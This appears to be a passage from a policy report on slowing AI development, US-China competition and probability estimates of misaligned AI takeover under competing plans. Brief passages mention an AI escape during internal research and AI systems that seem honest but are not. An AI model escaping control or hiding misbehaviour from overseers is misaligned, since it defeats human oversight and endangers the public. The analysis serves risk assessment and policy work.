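Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and to seek a deal if China then races ahead recklessly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested limiting leading companies to 20 percent of their compute for research and training, with the rest reserved for customers. They now use perhaps half for research. Officials could check compliance fairly easily, and customers might pay slightly lower prices. He guessed that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

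The guess is reasonable. Cutting the research share from 50 to 20 percent leaves research with 40 percent of its former compute. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, it would slow by about 37 percent, since √0.4 is about 0.63.

Kokotajlo thinks China need not gain much, because its progress is "parasitic" on America's. Chinese developers copy successful ideas and learn from leaked research. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kokotajlo assumes, without direct evidence, that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies.

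How much an American slowdown would hold China back is uncertain. *America First* defends the idea that it would, but acknowledges that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American companies have adopted. In the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that China has come within 2 percent of American AI while spending $50 billion to $80 billion a year, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States. China may have done this by copying American work, which a slowdown would limit, or through efficient research of its own, which could continue regardless.

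Suppose China is six months behind and the United States slows to 63 percent of its present pace. If Chinese progress didn't depend on America at all, China would catch up in

6 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 16 months.

China would need about 32 months to catch up if half of its progress came from following the United States, and it would never catch up if all of it did. Even 32 months would give the United States well over two years to negotiate or change course, so the policy doesn't require China to depend completely on American progress. But as two competitors draw level, copying gets easier only if the leader still has something new to copy, and a capable follower might then start to lead.

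Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from public American models, as *America First* suggests. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* adds questions about espionage, published research and access to compute. The case for milder rules doesn't depend much on the answers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that outside audits and location checks on chips would add a burden of perhaps 1 percent.

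A slowdown could also restrict the wrong activity. *America First* expresses the hope that American companies might release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve their lead. That might hold China back, but it would do little to prevent AI takeover. The Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened during OpenAI's internal research, with unreleased models. A limit on research compute addresses this risk more directly, because it restricts what companies can build as well as what they can sell.

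A rule of this kind would also give the government more power over AI. Kokotajlo wants a congressional committee or the Supreme Court to oversee the president's use of it. He suspects the United States is the less likely of the two countries to want a deal, even though it may take loss of control more seriously, because a country in the lead can more easily believe that all is well. The same complacency could prevent domestic regulation. Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, although in the race models a lead is what allows a country to slow down.

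### What real restraint would look like

Real restraint would require a developer to give up something it badly wanted. For example, a company might delay training a stronger model for six months because it could not show that the model would be safe, even while a competitor released one. The delay would also apply to systems used only by the company's own staff, and someone outside the company would have to agree before work resumed. OpenAI's pauses met part of this standard because they stopped internal work at some sacrifice, but OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

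A government would take a substantial step by passing a law that let officials block a training run. Using the law against a leading American company while the company's lobbyists warned about China would be much stronger evidence that the government was willing to restrain AI development. A limit on research compute would also be evidence if it stayed in force through the first bad quarter for AI shares. The clearest sign of restraint between the United States and China would be a shared limit that each had let the other's inspectors check and that had already delayed a model both wanted.

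The accord offers a smaller test much sooner. If the auditors hired by 31 December find a serious fault in a model that is nearly ready for release, the company will have to choose between keeping its launch date and following their advice.

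## How the assumptions combine

A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is plausible. If a plan needs several things to go right, the chance that they all do is usually well below the chance of the least likely one. But a plan that can still work if one part fails may have better odds than any single part.

### Eight conditions in one plan

The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this point about the safety plan that Google published in April 2025. The essay's author thought it the best plan from any leading AI company, but listed eight conditions that it depends on:

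- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger systems appear, there is enough time to develop safeguards.
- Google, or somebody else, can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous abilities if a system has them.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can supervise it so well that it doesn't need to be aligned.
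- Google spends enough compute on alignment research, even when something else would be more profitable.
- An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

The essay doesn't attach probabilities to these. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of holding, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all eight hold is

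0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If a plan depends on eight independent conditions and each is 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 17 percent. Two people who both call every condition "likely" could therefore disagree widely about whether the plan will work.

The essay recommends "breadth-first" plans, which combine measures that rely on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. In the simplest case there are three independent routes to safety, any one of which would be enough. If each has a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

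1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

Each of these three routes will probably fail, but at least one will probably succeed. Google's plan will probably fail even though each of its conditions will probably hold, because it needs all of them to hold.

Real plans mix the two patterns. Google's condition about the AI that does the alignment research is met if any one of three things is true. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of being true, the condition would have an 87.5 percent chance of being met. Google also has two lines of defence, one to stop a model from pursuing misaligned goals and another to limit the damage if it does.

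According to the essay, the halt that Barnett and Scher favour depends on fewer conditions than their other scenarios and could succeed in several ways. But as a footnote points out, the number of conditions matters less than the chance that they all hold. A halt requires most of the world's powerful governments to agree to it, which could easily be less likely than all eight of Google's conditions holding.

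### When conditions hold or fail together

Both calculations assume independence, and the answers change a lot without it. If Google's eight conditions never failed at the same time, their 10 percent chances of failure would add up to 80 percent, and the plan would work 20 percent of the time. If they always failed together, it would work 90 percent of the time.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some conditions share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the company and its regulators are careful, in which case each condition has a 98 percent chance of holding, or careless, in which case each has an 82 percent chance. Each condition still has a 90 percent chance overall, but all eight now hold together

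(0.98⁸ + 0.82⁸) ÷ 2 ≈ 53 percent

of the time. A shared cause has the reverse effect on the three routes. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that each route works half the time, or hard, so that each works a tenth of the time. The chance that at least one works falls to 57 percent.

| | Independent | Shared cause | Always hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90%, all needed | 43% | 53% | 90% |
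| Three routes at 30%, one enough | 66% | 57% | 30% |

Correlation between assumptions makes a plan more likely to succeed if everything has to go right, and less likely if the plan relies on backups. Backups in AI safety may be quite strongly correlated. If alignment turns out to be much harder than people expect, then better training, better audits and automated alignment research could all fail for the same reason. But correlation could improve the odds for Karnofsky's more hopeful view. If the three objections to it were either all right or all wrong, the chance that all three are wrong would rise from 22 to 60 percent.

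A long list of conditions can also make a plan look worse than it is. People often estimate the chance of each step on its own, when they should estimate it assuming the earlier steps have already happened. A reader might give a US-China deal a 20 percent chance, and give China only a 30 percent chance of admitting foreign inspectors. Multiplying these gives 6 percent. But China would mainly have to decide about inspectors if its leaders were worried enough to sign a deal, and in that case the chance that they admit inspectors might be 80 percent. The chance of both is then 16 percent.

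People are also reluctant to say that anything is 99 percent likely. If a critic splits a single 90 percent condition into three parts, and readers give each part 90 percent, the combined probability falls to 73 percent even though the plan is the same. A critic who kept splitting conditions could make any plan look hopeless. Forecasters sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Google's third and fourth conditions are open to this objection, because a company with tests good enough to reveal dangerous abilities would probably also have a fair idea of which abilities are dangerous.

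A detailed plan can seem less likely to work than a vague one because its assumptions are easier to see. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, points out that nobody has published other proposals for advanced AI as scenarios in nearly as much depth as *AI 2040*. A sceptic can multiply the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2040*, but can't do the same for a proposal that says only that America should stay ahead, even though that proposal may need just as many things to go right.

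Finally, a plan can fail without an AI takeover following. The danger might be smaller than feared, or somebody else might solve the problem. If there were a 30 percent chance of avoiding takeover even after one of Google's conditions failed, the overall chance would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

### Which assumptions support each other

Delay, alignment research and diplomacy mostly help one another. Extra years give researchers time to work and governments time to negotiate. Alignment research could produce evidence that frightens governments into a deal, which would extend the delay. The chance that all three assumptions hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

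The length of a slowdown is only a rough guide to its value. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk depends heavily on what happens during the slowdown, especially on how much safety research people get from AI systems. If developers could safely build and use AI systems that are capable researchers, a five-year slowdown with them might achieve more than a ten-year slowdown without them.

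The cause of a delay in AI development also matters. An international agreement gives researchers time while governments are cooperating. A depression or a war over Taiwan could also give them time, but it would make a US-China agreement less likely. Someone who counts both such a shock and an agreement as reasons for optimism can't treat them as independent.

The assumptions that AI systems will behave well and that governments will be cautious back each other up, because each is most likely to hold when the other fails. If AI systems behave well, leaders will see less reason to slow development, but a slowdown will also be less necessary. If the systems visibly misbehave, their help with alignment will be worth less, but it will be easier to win support for a slowdown.

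This works only if people can see the misbehaviour. If systems seem honest but are not, governments have no reason to stop and researchers will trust help they should refuse, so both protections fail at once. The hidden failures Kokotajlo describes would therefore be worse than visible ones, and they are also harder to fix.

The visible misbehaviour of 2026 has influenced companies more than heads of state. A week before Trump and Xi met in September, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps hostile to one. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely, but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

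### Risk and political will

Some forecasters estimate directly how likely takeover would be under different policies, instead of multiplying probabilities. Their estimates are judgements. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, so a forecaster who says 45 percent could not show that 35 percent was wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt published one such set nine months before *AI 2040*, of which he is a co-author. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need less and less political will, with takeover risks that rise from 7 to 75 percent. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Charbel Raphael set out the risk under each plan beside the chance that events would follow it:

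| Plan | Effort on safety | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of work | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited compute | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

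Multiplying each plan's takeover risk by the plan's probability and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38 percent. Plans D and E account for more than 31 of those 38 points. Plan A accounts for less than half a point because it is unlikely and fairly safe.

Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on advancing Plans C and D. The arithmetic gives this some support. Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan D would cut the overall risk by 3 points, and moving ten from D to C would cut it by 2.5. Moving ten from D to A would cut it by 3.8, but that would mean tripling the chance of a plan that requires two rival governments to cooperate.

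Charbel Raphael objected that competition from China might prevent the United States from using its lead to work on safety under Plan B. He obtained a reassessment from Claude that put the Plan B risk at about 27 percent, roughly double the original estimate. This change alone would raise the overall risk by only 1.4 percentage points. But he also argued that the objection applies to other plans in which one side slows down without China's agreement, and Plan C depends on a lead just as much as Plan B does.

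There is already some evidence against such leads. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consulting firm's guide to that scenario, describes how the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. The project had expected the leading companies to be three to nine months apart, but the gap was closer to zero to two months. If no company had a lead large enough to be useful and every Plan C turned into Plan D, Greenblatt's overall risk would rise from 38 to about 44 percent. A single false assumption would then weaken plans that look like separate chances of success.

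### The comparison in *AI 2040*

"Comparing Possible Plans", Eli Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*, estimates the results of attempting each plan from early 2029. Its plan letters resemble Greenblatt's, but the definitions have changed, and Plan B now includes sabotage of China's AI projects. Hamamoto gives these figures from the supplement. The last column shows the range of estimates from five of the six authors, and the other columns show Lifland's medians. Takeoff here is the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take control.

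| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
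| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The table has no separate row for Plan S, a full halt, which falls under "other". Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

Plan A's takeoff is only six times as long as Plan D's, but Lifland expects it to include a million researcher-years of safety work instead of 200. Five thousand times as much work improves the odds of avoiding takeover only about eightfold, from 3 to 1 against to about 2.6 to 1 in favour. Lifland must therefore think that extra safety work helps much less after a while, or that a good part of the remaining risk comes from things more research would not fix, such as the collapse of the deal.

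Avoiding takeover is also far from enough to ensure a great future. Even under Plan A, Lifland expects a great future in fewer than six out of ten cases where people avoid takeover, and under Plan D in four out of ten. Part of the reason is that aligned AI has to be aligned with somebody. The AI Futures Project expects the winners of a race to be a tiny group, perhaps even one person, who would have the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

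### Where the authors disagree

The authors nearly agree about Plan A, with estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover ranging from 70 to 81 percent. They disagree much more about plans that leave little time. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of avoiding takeover at about 30 percent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about two-thirds and Greenblatt at about 80 percent. For Plan D, under somewhat looser assumptions, the estimates range from Kokotajlo's 10 percent to Greenblatt's 55 percent.

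Kokotajlo and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about how likely alignment is to succeed when it is rushed. This affects how much each should be willing to give up for a treaty. Replacing a race with Plan A would improve the chance of avoiding takeover by at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates, and by at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A carries a roughly 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but the supplement's estimates imply a 19 to 30 percent risk of takeover. He may have meant something narrower than misaligned takeover in general, or a version of the plan that governments carry out unusually well. The interview also gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens, which is higher than the supplement's 3 to 15 percent, perhaps because the wording is looser.

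Greenblatt's figures for Plans C and D have barely changed since 2025, but his 7 percent risk for Plan A is far below any author's current estimate. The two versions of Plan A differ, and the authors may also have found more ways for it to go wrong when they wrote out a decade of international cooperation in detail.

### A weighted average

An overall forecast has to include both the chance that governments adopt a plan and the chance that it works. The midpoint of the authors' range for the chance that Plan A happens is 9 percent. Multiplying that by Lifland's 72 percent chance that the plan works gives only about a 6.5 percent chance that governments adopt Plan A and people avoid takeover.

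Most of the hope is in the other plans. The midpoints for all five add up to 89.5 percent, and the rest belongs to "other" outcomes for which Lifland gives no estimate. Leaving those out, the average chance of avoiding takeover is

(9 × 72 + 11.5 × 50 + 16.5 × 45 + 15 × 40 + 37.5 × 25) ÷ 89.5 ≈ 39 percent.

No author holds this combination of views. The midpoint for Plan D, for example, is higher than four of the five authors' figures because Larsen's 50 percent raises it. Replacing the midpoint with the average of the five figures changes the result by less than a percentage point.

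Now suppose that ten points move from Plan D to Plan A:

(19 × 72 + 11.5 × 50 + 16.5 × 45 + 15 × 40 + 27.5 × 25) ÷ 89.5 ≈ 44 percent.

More than doubling the chance of a treaty raises humanity's overall chance of avoiding takeover by about 5 percentage points. That would be a very large gain for a political campaign to achieve, but takeover would still be more likely than not.

The disagreement about Plan D has a larger effect. The original average falls from 39 to 33 percent if Kokotajlo's 10 percent replaces Lifland's 25, and rises to 52 with Greenblatt's 55 percent. The ten-point shift changes the average by about 7 points with Kokotajlo's figure but only 2 with Greenblatt's. A forecaster would therefore learn more from evidence about whether hurried alignment works than from news of a summit. Politicians, by contrast, can affect which plan their country follows but can't make alignment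 easier.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of those ten points, because it assumes that Plan A works equally well however governments come to adopt it. A government with broad public support and a real fear of AI would enforce the deal more carefully than one that campaigners had narrowly persuaded to sign. Most of the extra cases would be of the second kind, so their chance of success might be well below 72 percent.

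A campaign for a treaty could still do some good if it failed. If it produced only serious domestic regulation, and that moved ten points from Plan D to Plan C+, the average would rise by about 2 points without any help from China.
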